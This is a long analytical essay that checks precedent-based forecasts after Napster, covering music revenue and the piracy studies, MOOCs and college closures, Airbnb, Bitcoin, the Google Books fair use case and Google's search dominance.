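Copyright disputes over piano rolls and cable television had both ended in a compulsory licence, and two law professors wanted the same for file sharing. In 2003, Neil Netanel proposed a government levy, averaging about 4% of the retail price, on goods and services that file sharing made more valuable. Copyright owners would share the money according to how often people used their works, and noncommercial sharing would become legal. William Fisher's book *Promises to Keep* (2004) proposed taxes on internet access and recording equipment, and the government would distribute the revenue in a similar way.

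Both men argued for a policy without predicting that Congress would adopt it, so their arguments can't be scored as forecasts. Other people could still have inferred from precedent that Congress would legalise file sharing in return for a levy, but it never did. The French National Assembly came closer, voting for such a scheme in December 2005 but reversing itself three months later.

A forecast that streaming would get compulsory licences would have been partly right, because they reached the parts of the business that most resembled radio and piano rolls. Internet radio stations that do not let listeners choose the song pay for recordings at rates set by law. SoundExchange, which collects these payments, distributed $1.05 billion in 2024 (Bass 2025, *2024 Year-End Revenue Report*). In 2018 Congress extended the piano-roll licence by creating a blanket version that covers songwriters' reproduction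 rights on streaming services. But services such as Spotify have to negotiate with record companies for the recordings themselves, which account for most of the money.

### What happened to record sales

The RIAA has published the retail value of American recorded music since 1973. The table below starts in 1999, the peak of the CD era, and uses the consumer price index to convert each total to 2024 dollars. The 1999 figure comes from the RIAA's *Manufacturers' Unit Shipments and Retail Dollar Value* (2009).

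| Year | Retail revenue | In 2024 dollars | Compared with 1999, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $14.6bn | $27.5bn | |
| 2003 | $11.9bn | $20.2bn | −26% |
| 2010 | $6.9bn | $9.9bn | −64% |
| 2015 | $7.0bn | $9.3bn | −66% |
| 2021 | $15.0bn | $17.4bn | −37% |
| 2024 | $17.7bn | $17.7bn | −36% |

The recovery came almost entirely from paid subscriptions, which grew from 10.8 million in 2015 to 100 million in 2024. Downloads, which had looked like the industry's future, fell from 43% of revenue in 2012 to 2% in 2024. WIPO Magazine's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (2025) reports that worldwide revenue rose from $14 billion in 2014 to $29.6 billion in 2024.

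Without adjusting for inflation, American recorded-music revenue passed its 1999 level in 2021. After inflation, it has hardly changed since 2021 and is still more than a third below the 1999 peak. The country also had about 60 million more people in 2024 than in 1999, so real spending per person was little more than half its 1999 level. However, the switch from records to CDs had made the 1999 peak unusually high.

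Recent revenue is harder to compare with 1999. Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026) explains that the RIAA switched in 2025 from retail value to wholesale, which is what shops and services pay record companies. Comparing the wholesale $11.5 billion with the retail $14.6 billion of 1999 would wrongly suggest that the industry is still smaller in nominal terms. Wholesale revenue grew 3.1% in 2025, slightly faster than inflation, and the RIAA's *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026) shows growth of 6.9% in the first half of 2026.

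### How much of the fall file sharing caused

The economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf published the best-known defence of file sharing in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2007. They observed 1.75 million downloads on file-sharing servers over the last 17 weeks of 2002 and compared them with the American sales of 680 albums. Popular albums attract both buyers and downloaders, so a simple comparison would not show whether downloads affected sales. They needed something that changed the number of downloads without affecting American demand, and they chose German school holidays. German teenagers shared more files when they were at home, and about a sixth of American downloads came from Germany.

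Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf found that a large increase in downloading (one standard deviation) reduced an album's sales by an estimated 368 copies a week, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also ruled out a total loss from file sharing of more than 24.1 million albums in 2002. According to the RIAA, CD shipments fell by 79 million that year, so even this upper limit would explain less than a third of the fall.

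Stan Liebowitz, the main critic of this result, had shown in 1985 that photocopying did not hurt the publishers of academic journals, because they could charge libraries more for copies that many people would photocopy. In 2002 he still saw little sign of damage from downloading, but by 2003 the sales figures had convinced him that the damage was significant. He could explain why the photocopying precedent had failed. A publisher knows which subscribers are libraries, but a record company cannot identify the CD buyer whose copy will supply thousands of strangers, so it cannot charge that person more.

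In 2008 Liebowitz compared record sales in 99 American cities between 1998 and 2003, using internet access as a proxy for file sharing. He concluded that file sharing had caused the entire decline and had also prevented growth that would otherwise have occurred. However, internet access gave people other new ways to spend their time, which could have reduced record sales too. Nobody else could rerun the main test in the rival study by Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf because its download data never became public, and Liebowitz disputed the supporting tests that he could check. In a 2010 review of the research, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf accepted that piracy might explain up to a fifth of the decline.

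According to the RIAA, CD shipments reached a record 942.5 million in 2000, when Napster was at its height, which is evidence against the view that downloading simply replaced buying. Another explanation for why revenue later fell is that people stopped buying albums once they could buy single songs. The average CD had a list price of $13.65 in 1999, and a downloaded song cost 99 cents in 2008. But retail revenue fell by almost a fifth between 1999 and 2003, and Apple's iTunes Store opened only in April 2003. File sharing probably caused a substantial part of the early fall, and cheap single songs probably contributed more later, but their exact shares remain unsettled.

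### Lemley's list of false alarms

Lemley made the fullest forecast based on precedent in an essay he first circulated in 2010. It covers more than a dozen technologies that threatened people who sold creative work. The painter Paul Delaroche reportedly declared painting dead when he first saw a daguerreotype. Broadcasters fought cable television up to the Supreme Court and later sued for the right to appear on it. In 2002 the head of Turner Broadcasting said that skipping commercials with a digital recorder was theft.

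The abstract, as Copyhype quotes it, concludes that "it is likely the sky isn't falling this time either." The published version is more careful, conceding that the sky may be falling this time but saying that the industries which had raised so many false alarms could hardly expect anyone to believe them.

How accurate the forecasts for record companies look depends on the year. After inflation, the companies' revenue was 64% below its 1999 level in 2010 and 66% below in 2015, so a reader in either year could fairly have said that much of the predicted collapse had happened. The companies are now growing and their revenue, unadjusted for inflation, is higher than ever, so the forecast that they would survive was right.

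Some of Lemley's evidence at the time was weak, however. He pointed out that Americans made more legal music purchases in 2008 than ever before, but that count treats a 99-cent song as equal to an album. By the RIAA's figures, units sold rose 60% between 1999 and 2008, while revenue fell 42%.

His advice on how the industry would survive also has a mixed record. He expected people to pay for convenience, as they do with streaming. He doubted that advertising could bring in enough, and advertising-supported services supplied about 10% of the industry's American revenue in 2024. But he said that innovation would not work if developers first needed the collective permission of content owners, and on-demand streaming developed under that requirement. Spotify reached the United States in 2011, almost three years after its European launch, because it first had to agree terms with the record companies,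 which also took shares in it.

The verdict also depends on whose fortunes are considered. In *50 Ways to Love Your Data with the RIAA's Josh Friedlander* (2023), Friedlander says the collapse meant fewer professional recording artists and fewer jobs. The artists who remained have somewhat better contracts. The British competition regulator found in 2022 that the average royalty rate in major-label deals had risen from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021, but it also estimated that 12 million streams a year would earn an artist only about £12,000. No data series on musicians' incomes is good enough to show whether they are better or worse off than in 1999.

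Listeners have done well. Lemley wrote that the purpose of copyright is to ensure a continual supply of new work, and the economist Joel Waldfogel found no sign that the quality of new music fell in the decade after Napster.

Newspapers, which Lemley grouped with music and film, did badly. The Pew Research Center estimates that American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $26 billion in 2010 to about $9 billion in 2020, and that their newsroom employment fell from about 71,000 in 2008 to about 31,000 in 2020. Copying was a minor cause, since advertisers had moved to websites where advertising worked better.

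| Forecast | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow, 2000: no property in cyberspace | Law | Wrong |
| Bowie, 2002: no copyright within ten years | Law | Wrong |
| Bowie, 2002: music like running water | Technology | Partly right; slower than he expected |
| Bowie, 2002: only touring left to sell | Incumbents | Partly right |
| Lemley, 2010: the sky isn't falling on music | Incumbents | Right, though it looked wrong in 2015 |
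| Lemley, 2010: the sky isn't falling on newspapers | Incumbents | Wrong |

The case of newspapers supports an objection Terry Hart made on Copyhype soon after Lemley's essay appeared. Hart complained that Lemley had treated painters, publishers, broadcasters and record companies as one "content industry", when often all they had in common was copyright. He suggested sorting the technologies into those that made copying possible for the first time, those that changed how people experienced a work, and those that only made copying easier. He put MP3 files in the last group, and said it made little sense in such cases to scrap a whole business model. This was also a forecast of a kind, and it turned out badly, because the record companies recovered by switching their main business from selling copies to renting out access to all their music at once.

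Hart made a better point about radio, which Lemley had counted among the false alarms. Hart cited Liebowitz's finding that record sales took nearly 25 years to recover from radio's arrival, although the Depression was partly responsible. After Napster, revenue took 22 years to regain its 1999 level in nominal terms, and it has still not done so after inflation. For a record company in 1999, radio would have been the most accurate precedent on Lemley's list.

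## Online courses, Airbnb and Bitcoin as the next Napster

By 2012 many people had concluded from Napster that the record companies had won in court but lost control of how people bought music. Between 2011 and 2014 writers applied this lesson to universities, hotels and money.

### Albums, songs and degrees

Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University and wrote about the internet, made the most detailed comparison in *Napster, Udacity, and the Academy* (2012). He compared Napster with the massive open online course (MOOC), a set of video lectures, readings and self-marking tests that anyone could join, usually for free. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig had offered Stanford's introductory course on artificial intelligence in this form. 160,000 people signed up and 23,000 finished, so Thrun left to found Udacity, a company that made such courses.

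Shirky compared the MOOC to the MP3 file, Udacity to Napster, universities to record companies, the degree to the album and the single course to the song. Record companies had made people buy ten mediocre songs to get three good ones, until Napster let them take only the three. Colleges likewise sold a bundle, he argued, and offered only "the best lecture a local employee can produce that morning". If enough students found the price intolerable, they would seek learning without the degree, as listeners had sought songs without the CD. A writer quoted in National Review made the same comparison, saying that iTunes had made the album irrelevant but not the musician.

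Shirky expected Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Swarthmore and Duke to be fine if this happened. He called Bridgerland Applied Technology College and the University of Arkansas at Little Rock "maybe not fine", and the for-profit Kaplan College "definitely not fine". The philosopher John Holbo (2013), in *Shirky, Udacity and the University*, called this kind of prophecy sensible but frustratingly "bet-hedging". Shirky had allowed that Udacity might not survive and had made his predictions about the colleges conditional. But he also predicted, without conditions, that universities would probably handle the change as badly as the music business had, and that open courses would improve their quality and certification faster than colleges could cut costs or take more students.

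### Christensen's forecast

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, argued from a class of industries that included music. In his theory of disruptive innovation, a cheap and crude product first serves people who have no alternative, then improves until mainstream customers switch to it. He and Michael Horn applied this theory to online learning in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen and Michael Horn discuss the crisis in U.S. higher education* (2011). They wrote that established players typically do not survive such disruption, and that the exceptions had set up independent divisions to sell the new product. They did not list the industries in their class or count the survivors, so readers have no base rate to check.

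The numbers they attached to the theory kept changing. Christensen said in 2011 that half of America's 4,000 colleges and universities would be bankrupt in 10 to 15 years. In 2013 he and Horn wrote in the *New York Times* that the bottom 25% of every tier would disappear or merge within 10 to 15 years. That year he also said, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Clayton Christensen*, that he would be very surprised if hundreds of universities were not in bankruptcy within ten years. In 2017 he stood by the figure of half, and the Washington Examiner's *Prediction* gave the new deadline as nine years. Legal Insurrection quotes him and Horn later admitting that they had "played with those predictions over time".

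### What became of the courses and the colleges

The education researchers Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in *Science* in 2019 that about 3% of people who registered for Harvard's and MIT's MOOCs on edX in 2017–18 completed them. About half of registrants never opened the course, so the low completion rate exaggerates how many gave up. Even among people who had paid for a verified certificate, only 46% finished.

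The companies changed their business or their owners. Thrun told *Fast Company* in 2013 that Udacity had "a lousy product", and the company turned to job training, much of it paid for by employers. The consultancy Accenture bought it in 2024. In 2021, Harvard and MIT sold edX, which they had founded as a nonprofit, for $800 million to 2U, a company that ran online degrees for universities. 2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 and emerged two months later owned by its lenders, with edX still running. Coursera, the largest of the platforms, had more than 160 million registered learners by the end of 2024, but it sells many of its certificates and degrees on behalf of universities.

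American colleges had 20.1 million students at their peak in 2011 and 19.4 million in autumn 2025, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures quoted in *Fall 2025 enrollment data* (Alexander, 2026). *Experts say higher education is an industry in turmoil* (Marcus, 2026) gives a larger fall of 2 million, based on federal statistics. The National Student Clearinghouse (2026) found enrolment broadly stable in autumn 2026, with growth at community colleges.

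Christensen's forecast of half was far too high. The table compares the number of institutions eligible for federal student aid in 2012–13 (Inside Higher Ed) with the number in 2024–25 (College Raptor's *How many colleges are in the U.S.?*). The two counts may not cover exactly the same territory, so the changes are approximate.

| Type of institution | 2012–13 | 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
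| Public | 2,009 | 1,869 | −7% |
| Private nonprofit | 1,880 | 1,674 | −11% |
| For-profit | 3,527 | 2,083 | −41% |

For-profit schools, which include many small trade schools, account for most of the losses. Several for-profit universities were early sellers of online degrees. Christensen had named the University of Phoenix as one that could cut its prices by 60% and still make money, but it shrank from about 470,000 students in 2010 to fewer than 100,000. Government rules on student aid caused much of the sector's decline. Horn pointed out that he and Christensen had never called for-profits inherently disruptive, and that their favourite examples were two nonprofits, Western Governors University and Southern New Hampshire University. Both have since grown to be among the country's largest universities. Online learning in general spread as the two men expected. About a quarter of American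 students now study wholly online, roughly double the share in 2012.

The colleges' own history was a better guide than the history of other industries. In *Are More Colleges Closing?*, Phil Muehlenbeck and Karina Pineda (2019) calculated that fewer than 0.5% of nonprofit colleges closed each year, a rate at which about 7% would close in 15 years. They wrote for the American Council on Education, the colleges' own association, but their estimate was much closer to the actual outcome than Christensen's prediction that half would close. They also noted that the management writer Peter Drucker predicted in 1997 that research universities would be gone within 30 years, and that none had closed by 2019.

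Muehlenbeck and Pineda were not worried enough about later closures. They counted 10.6 nonprofit closures a year between 2015 and 2019, whereas Marcus reports nearly 150 closures of private nonprofit colleges alone in the past ten years. Robert Farrington's *9 Colleges Closing In 2026* (2026) lists nine nonprofits that closed or announced closure this year, and ten mergers complete or in progress. Huron, a consultancy, projects that 442 of the 1,700 remaining private nonprofits risk closing or merging within ten years. That is 26%, close to the quarter that Christensen and Horn forecast, but it would come about a decade later than they predicted.

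The main cause would also be different. Marcus attributes the closures mainly to falling enrolment, and the number of 18-year-olds is now shrinking too. Horn (2018) said in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* that disruption had only ever been part of the argument. He stressed colleges' costs and their discounts, which had reached an average of 49.9% of the listed tuition for new full-time students at private colleges. A bankruptcy count would miss most failures in any case, because failing colleges close or merge rather than file for bankruptcy and lose access to federal student aid.

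### Why the degree outlasted the album

Unlike a song, which gives the same pleasure outside its album, a course loses much of its job-market value when taken outside a degree. Holbo had named credentialing among the functions that a university bundles. Shirky himself wrote in January 2014 that most students wanted training and "a certificate of hireability", which helps explain why free lectures did not draw them away.

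Georgia Tech came close to testing this explanation. In 2014 it began an online master's degree in computer science with Udacity, which cost about $7,000 and used the same kind of recorded lectures but led to an ordinary degree. Enrolment passed 10,000. The economists Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais found that most of these students would not otherwise have enrolled in any programme, so the degree mostly attracted new students rather than taking them from campuses.

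The other possible explanation is student motivation. A song takes three minutes and is enjoyable, whereas an online course takes months of work with nobody expecting the homework. In 2013, San José State University tried supplying the credential and little else by offering credit for three Udacity courses at $150 each. Pass rates in the first term were far below those on campus, and the university suspended the project. Pass rates rose that summer, when about half of the students already held a degree.

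The credential explains better than motivation does why colleges kept their students, since people who never enrol in a MOOC cannot be put off by its difficulty. Motivation explains why those who did enrol seldom finished, and why a cheap credential helped mainly people who had already succeeded at college. Napster was also a weaker comparison because it gave away the same recordings that the record companies were selling, while Udacity gave away new courses and left degrees to the universities. Universities had nothing to sue over, and Stanford, Harvard and MIT supplied many of the early MOOCs themselves.

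Shirky's condition therefore never came true, so his list of colleges can't be judged right or wrong. Kaplan sold its campuses in 2015 and their new owner closed them abruptly in 2018, but this had little to do with MOOCs. Little Rock has lost about a third of its students, and Bridgerland is still open. Music did not stay unbundled either, since a streaming subscription bundles far more songs than an album.

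### Airbnb

Shirky turned to Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, at a conference at New York University in 2014. According to Next City's *Finish This Sentence*, he started with a French bus company that had sued a group of cleaning women for sharing cars to work, and said that hotels were now doing the same thing as the bus company. Napster needed no new hard drives because it connected music already on people's computers, and Airbnb similarly used rooms that already existed.

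He expected such services to pass through five stages: technical possibility, social adoption, regulatory reaction, civil disobedience and negotiated settlement. The settlement would let the public keep some of what it had gained, just as it had kept the ability to buy single songs after Napster. Nancy Scola, a reporter for Next City, doubted that the public would gain much. She wrote that power in music had passed from the record companies to a few gatekeepers such as Apple, and that Airbnb might leave behind little more than cheaper rates at some new small hotels.

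Many cities did reach a settlement. San Francisco legalised short lets in 2014 for hosts who registered, with a cap of 90 nights a year when the host was away. Airbnb later sued over the city's enforcement, then settled in 2017 and agreed to remove unregistered hosts. London allows short lets for up to 90 nights a year without planning permission.

New York City went much further. A 2010 state law already barred most rentals of whole flats for under 30 days, but many hosts ignored it. Under Local Law 18, which the city began to enforce in September 2023, hosts had to register, stay in the home during the visit and take no more than two guests. Booking sites could not process payments for unregistered hosts. Airbnb called the law a de facto ban and sued, but lost. Its short-term listings in the city fell from about 22,000 to a few thousand within months.

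Airbnb's fate was the reverse of Napster's. The company prospered, with revenue of $11.1 billion in 2024, while one of its most famous markets nearly disappeared. Copyright is national law, so one federal injunction could close Napster everywhere. Housing rules are mostly local, and no single city supplied more than a few per cent of Airbnb's revenue. Hosts were also easier to police than people downloading songs at home, because a flat has an address and neighbours who complain.

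Hotels survived too, but Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers estimated in 2017 that Airbnb had cut hotel revenue in Austin, Texas, by 8% to 10%, with cheaper hotels most affected.

### Bitcoin

*Will Bitcoin Meet Napster's Fate?*, a 2014 article on the digital currency news site CoinDesk, drew a gloomier lesson from the same case. According to the article, business interests had used Napster's legal troubles to take over its idea and profit from it. Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send to one another without a bank, might likewise give way to "something more favorable to governments and banks", and the article described Apple Pay as an early attempt at this. It included an objection from Fabio Federici, whose company tracked Bitcoin data: "there's no copyright on the dollar bill".

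Bitcoin has not been replaced. It traded at a few hundred dollars in late 2014 and passed $120,000 in 2025. American regulators approved funds that hold it directly in January 2024, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered the government to hold its seized bitcoin as a reserve. The European Union licenses firms that trade it, but China declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal in 2021. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender that year, then dropped the requirement to accept it in 2025 as part of a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund.

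The article was more accurate about payments. A Federal Reserve survey found that about 8% of American adults held or used cryptocurrency in 2024, but only about 2% had paid for something or sent money with it. Phone payments tied to ordinary bank cards became routine. Stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers back with dollars, took over much of the movement of money between people and exchanges, and Congress gave them a legal framework in July 2025.

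Federici's objection gave one reason that Napster was a poor match for Bitcoin. Bitcoin does not copy anyone's property, so no owner could sue for damages on every unit. It also has no central index like Napster's for a court to shut down, because thousands of computers in many countries keep its records. Governments instead acted against companies that deal in it. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, agreed in 2023 to pay American authorities $4.3 billion over money-laundering and sanctions violations, and continued operating.

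### One source case, three targets

| Forecast | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shirky, 2012: open courses will improve certification faster than colleges cut costs | Technology | Wrong |
| Shirky, 2012: universities will probably do as badly as the music business | Incumbents | Wrong |
| Christensen and Horn, 2011: online learning will reach mainstream students | Technology | Right |
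| Christensen, 2011 and 2017: half of colleges bankrupt by about 2026 | Incumbents | Wrong |
| Christensen, 2013: hundreds of universities bankrupt within ten years | Incumbents | Partly right; hundreds closed, mostly for-profits |
| Christensen and Horn, 2013: a quarter of every tier gone by 2028 | Incumbents | Not yet decided, but very unlikely |
| Shirky, 2014: disputes over Airbnb end in a negotiated settlement | Law | Partly right; New York is the main exception |
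| CoinDesk, 2014: Bitcoin may give way to something friendlier to banks | Technology | Partly right; for payments only |

Napster was a fair guide to how quickly people would try something free or cheap, and Shirky was right that regulators would fight Airbnb. Napster was a poor guide to who would win, because that depended on who could stop each service and how far their power reached. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that needs no company to run it and that people kept using after the Grokster ruling, was a closer precedent for Bitcoin. The history of file sharing would have been little help in predicting what would happen to colleges, since most of their students were paying for a degree that nobody else could copy.

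## Search engines: copying the web and staying dominant

A search engine copies web pages itself, whereas Napster stored only an index of file names and its users did the copying. The search engine's software follows links across the web, downloads the pages and builds an index from the copies, without asking the pages' owners. When Google extended this practice to library books in 2004, authors and publishers sued, and commentators argued over which earlier copying case the courts would follow. Other observers compared Google with Netscape, AltaVista and Yahoo to forecast how long it would lead the search market.

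### Two precedents for scanning books

Google announced in December 2004 that it would scan books from the libraries of Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the University of Michigan and from the New York Public Library. People could search the full text, but for books still in copyright they would see only snippets, a few lines around the search term. Each library would get digital copies of its own books. In August 2005 Google offered to skip any title whose publisher objected, but it would not ask for permission first. The Authors Guild sued in New York on 20 September 2005, and five publishers sued a month later.

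Google was copying whole books, so its defence rested on fair use. *Google Print* (Rosini and Rudell, 2005) identified two rulings that framed the debate. Google preferred *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*. Arriba ran an image search engine that copied photographs from websites, shrank them to thumbnails and deleted the full-size copies. The photographer Leslie Kelly sued, and in 2003 the Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use because they helped people find pictures and were too small to replace the originals.

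The authors preferred the MP3.com case. MP3.com had bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers, so customers who proved they owned a CD could play it from any computer. In 2000 a New York judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled for the record companies. He held that the service might be innovative but merely repackaged the music and took over a licensing market that belonged to the copyright owners. MP3.com settled, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

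Google kept complete copies permanently, as MP3.com did, but showed the public only fragments, as Arriba did. Rosini and Rudell thought the case might depend on whether judges saw the stored copies as steps toward a legitimate use or as something valuable that authors should be able to license.

### Who expected Google to win

Jonathan Band (2005), in *The Authors Guild v. The Google Print Library Project*, argued that everything the Ninth Circuit had said about Arriba in *Kelly* applied equally to Google. Band represented internet companies and library associations, though not Google in this matter. He also argued that a New York court would follow *Kelly*, although it was not bound to, because *Kelly* relied heavily on *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision about a rap parody that every lower court had to follow. *Campbell* held that the more "transformative" a use is,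 meaning the more it adds a new purpose or character, the less it matters that the use is commercial.

Brian Sites, then a law student, collected 110 fair use rulings for *Google the Gozerian and Fair Use Slimed* (2006) and found that the copier had won 55 of them. Because a 50% base rate doesn't help predict who will win the next case, he looked at how closely each of the four fair use factors correlated with the outcome. The correlation was 0.87 for the effect on the market, 0.86 for the purpose of the use, and only 0.17 for the nature of the work. No copier in his sample had won with only the purpose and amount factors in its favor, so Google probably needed the market factor too.

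Sites admitted that judges may decide who should win and then line up the factors to match, which would produce the same correlations. He still predicted a finding of fair use. He called *Kelly* "almost completely on point" and distinguished MP3.com because it had given its users entire recordings. He also recognized that the main danger to Google was that a court might adopt Rakoff's reasoning about licensing.

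### Who expected Google to lose

That reasoning appeared within days of the first lawsuit. Technology Liberation Front's *Google Print Potentially Not Fair Use* (2005) pointed out that Amazon got publishers' permission before making their books searchable, as Google did in a separate programme for publishers, so a market for such licences already existed. A reply on the same blog, *More on Google Print* (2005), called the MP3.com ruling badly reasoned and Google's case much stronger than MP3.com's, but declined to predict a win because fair use rulings are hard to forecast.

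Others made firmer predictions. Mass Law Blog's *Google And The Digitization of The Planet's Books* (2005) sided with the copyright owners and rejected *Kelly* as a guide, because photographers had put their own pictures on the web and writers of printed books had not done the same with their work. It called a grant of summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to Google "almost inconceivable" and predicted that Google would settle for far less than it had planned. Elisabeth Hanratty's *Google Library* (2005) also concluded that a court was unlikely to find fair use. According to Sites, commentators on this side also cited a 1998 ruling against a company that relayed radio broadcasts over the telephone.

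*Justin Hughes's Predictions for 2006* compared Google with the file-sharing services Napster and Kazaa. Hughes, a law professor, said that all three attracted users with free content and sold advertising, as broadcast television did, but that television had always paid for its programmes. He thought Google would lose because of judges' sense of justice, as a court would struggle to explain why individuals could not copy some music while a rich corporation could copy every book. *The Copyright Chaos of Google Print* (2005), an article in the magazine eWeek, drew the opposite lesson from Napster because Google seemed to honour copyright rather than exploit it.

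Keith Kupferschmid (2005), in *Are Authors and Publishers Getting Scroogled?*, called the *Kelly* decision "anomalous" and saw no legal basis for Google's scanning. He worked for a trade association whose members included publishers and firms that license content. He also predicted that if Google won, its licensed programme for publishers would become obsolete, because Google would have no reason to ask for permission.

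Meanwhile, the case law on search engines was changing. In 2006 a Nevada court accepted Google's stored copies of web pages as fair use, but a Californian court ruled against its thumbnails of photographs from Perfect 10, an adult website that also sold small pictures for mobile phones. *Is Kelly Shifting Under Google's Feet?* (Westin, 2007) found new arguments for both sides in these decisions. Later that year the Ninth Circuit held that Google's thumbnails were probably fair use, and *Kelly* became a stronger precedent than it had been when most of the forecasters wrote.

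### The failed settlement and the rulings

In October 2008 the authors, the publishers and Google proposed a settlement. Google would pay $125 million and could sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected, sharing the revenue with them. The deal would have allowed Google to do much more than it had sought when it started scanning. After a hearing in February 2010, the law professor Doug Lichtman (2010) thought the judge would probably reject the deal, which he believed conflicted with copyright law, antitrust law and the rules for class actions. Judge Denny Chin rejected it on 22 March 2011 as unfair to the many authors who had taken no part in negotiating it.

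Judge Chin (2013) granted Google summary judgment in *The Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* on 14 November 2013, an outcome Mass Law Blog had thought almost inconceivable. He cited *Kelly* and the Perfect 10 appeal, and compared snippets of text to thumbnails of photographs, since both direct people to the original.

The Second Circuit upheld his decision on 16 October 2015. The judges relied mainly on the court's 2014 ruling in favor of HathiTrust, a digital library that several of Google's partner libraries had created with the scans. HathiTrust let people search the books without showing them any text, so the court had to decide whether Google's snippets made a difference. It gave the example of a reader who wants books on Einstein's theories and finds one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times. A snippet can show the reader that the book is irrelevant because Einstein is the name of the author's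 cat.

The court then examined how much a determined reader could extract. A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, and a search showed at most three from each book. Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one page in ten, and showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems. The judges accepted that snippets might cause authors "some loss of sales", but thought scattered fragments could not replace the book. They limited this conclusion to the system as it then worked.

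The licensing argument from MP3.com failed because existing licences covered different services from the one Google provided, and because an author has no exclusive right to supply information about a book. The Second Circuit also dismissed a line from the Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax ruling that would have hurt Google. It called the statement that every commercial use was presumptively unfair "enormously overstated". The Supreme Court refused to hear the authors' appeal in April 2016. AI companies have since cited the Second Circuit's ruling in their defence.

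The decisive similarity was in what the public could see, which Band and Sites had both stressed. Band was right that *Campbell* would lead New York judges to the same conclusion as Californian ones. Google was also somewhat lucky, because nobody in 2005 could have known that the appeal would be heard by Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the 2015 opinion and had coined "transformative use" in a 1990 article.

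Google's victory looked more obvious afterwards than it had before. Scrivener's Error's *Author's Guild v Google (4)* (2005) called the comparison with Arriba a "woeful misunderstanding". The same blog's *Google Books, Again (Heavy Sigh)* (2015) said that Google's victory should surprise no one, and blamed the Guild's legal approach. Matthew Sag wrote in *Google Books held to be fair use* that the case law had favoured Google even before the HathiTrust decision. That is a fair description of the law by 2013, but most of those who made a prediction in 2005 and 2006 had expected Google to lose.

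| Forecast about book scanning | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Band, 2005: a New York court will reason as in *Kelly* | Law | Right |
| Sites, 2006: fair use | Law | Right |
| Hanratty, 2005: fair use unlikely | Law | Wrong |
| Mass Law Blog, 2005: the copyright owners will win | Law | Wrong |
| Hughes, 2006: Google will lose, like Napster | Law | Wrong |
| Kupferschmid, 2005: a Google win will make its licensed programme obsolete | Incumbents | Wrong |

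Kupferschmid's forecast failed because publishers could still offer views of whole pages, which fair use did not cover. By early 2012 about 45,000 rights holders had put 2.5 million books into the licensed programme, and Google kept it going after winning the lawsuit.

### Google as the next Netscape

Netscape made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s. Microsoft then gave away its own browser with Windows and signed contracts that kept Netscape off new computers, and within a few years Netscape had lost nearly all its users. When Microsoft began building a search engine in 2003, journalists regularly asked whether Google would be next. In its prospectus, filed in April 2004, Google warned investors that Microsoft might build web search into Windows.

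Most of these writers asked a question or gave a warning, so there are few predictions to check. Charles Ferguson, who had sold a web software company to Microsoft, argued in *Technology Review* in January 2005 that search would become a war over technical standards, of the kind that Microsoft usually won. He thought Google could lose, as Netscape had, unless it made its search engine a platform on which other companies built their products. Google later gained platforms of its own, the Android phone system and the Chrome browser, so what happened to Google is not a clean test of his warning.

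Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, explained in *What Is Web 2.0* (September 2005) why the comparison between Google and Netscape might fail. Netscape had sold an application that ran on Microsoft's platform, and a platform usually beats an application. Google ran its service on its own computers and people reached it over the web, so he expected a contest between two platforms.

In March 2006 Neil Holloway, Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a Reuters conference that within six months Microsoft's search would be more relevant than Google's in the American market. The research firm Nielsen//NetRatings had put Google's share of American searches at 46% in November 2005, compared with 23% for Yahoo and 11% for Microsoft. Later court findings, which use a different measure, put Google's share at 80% in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had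 about 6%.

Microsoft tried to repeat what it had done to Netscape. In 2006 it put a search box in Internet Explorer that sent many users to its own engine, and Google complained to the Justice Department, which declined to intervene. But Google was already paying other companies, including Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to make it their default search engine, and in 2008 it released its own browser, Chrome. Searching then moved to phones, where Microsoft had almost no presence. The people who compared Google with Netscape were right that control of the default would matter a great deal, but they did not foresee that Google would control it.

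### "Search leaders are always displaced"

Once Google was dominant, the Netscape comparison gave way to a comparison with the search services of the 1990s, which suited Google better. The leading service had changed every few years in that decade. AltaVista, which Digital Equipment Corporation launched in 1995, was for a time the best search engine on the web. *Fortune* published *How Yahoo! Won the Search Wars* in March 1998, six months before Google became a company.

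Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, cited such history while regulators were investigating the company. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee in 2011, he said that entirely new models often supplant popular technologies, and he presented Siri, Apple's new voice assistant, as a competitor to Google's search. In a speech in Berlin in October 2014, he listed Yahoo, Nokia, BlackBerry and Microsoft as firms that had seemed unrivalled until newer ones disrupted them. He added that the next Google would not do what Google does, just as Google had not done what AOL did.

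The analogy with Yahoo has so far failed as a forecast about Google, which has led the market for more than twenty years. It rested on a few companies from the web's first decade, and they lost for reasons that did not apply to Google. AltaVista's owners turned it into a general portal instead of improving its search, and Yahoo relied on its rival Google for the search results on its own site from 2000 to 2004. Unlike Google, neither company spent billions of dollars a year to remain the default search engine.

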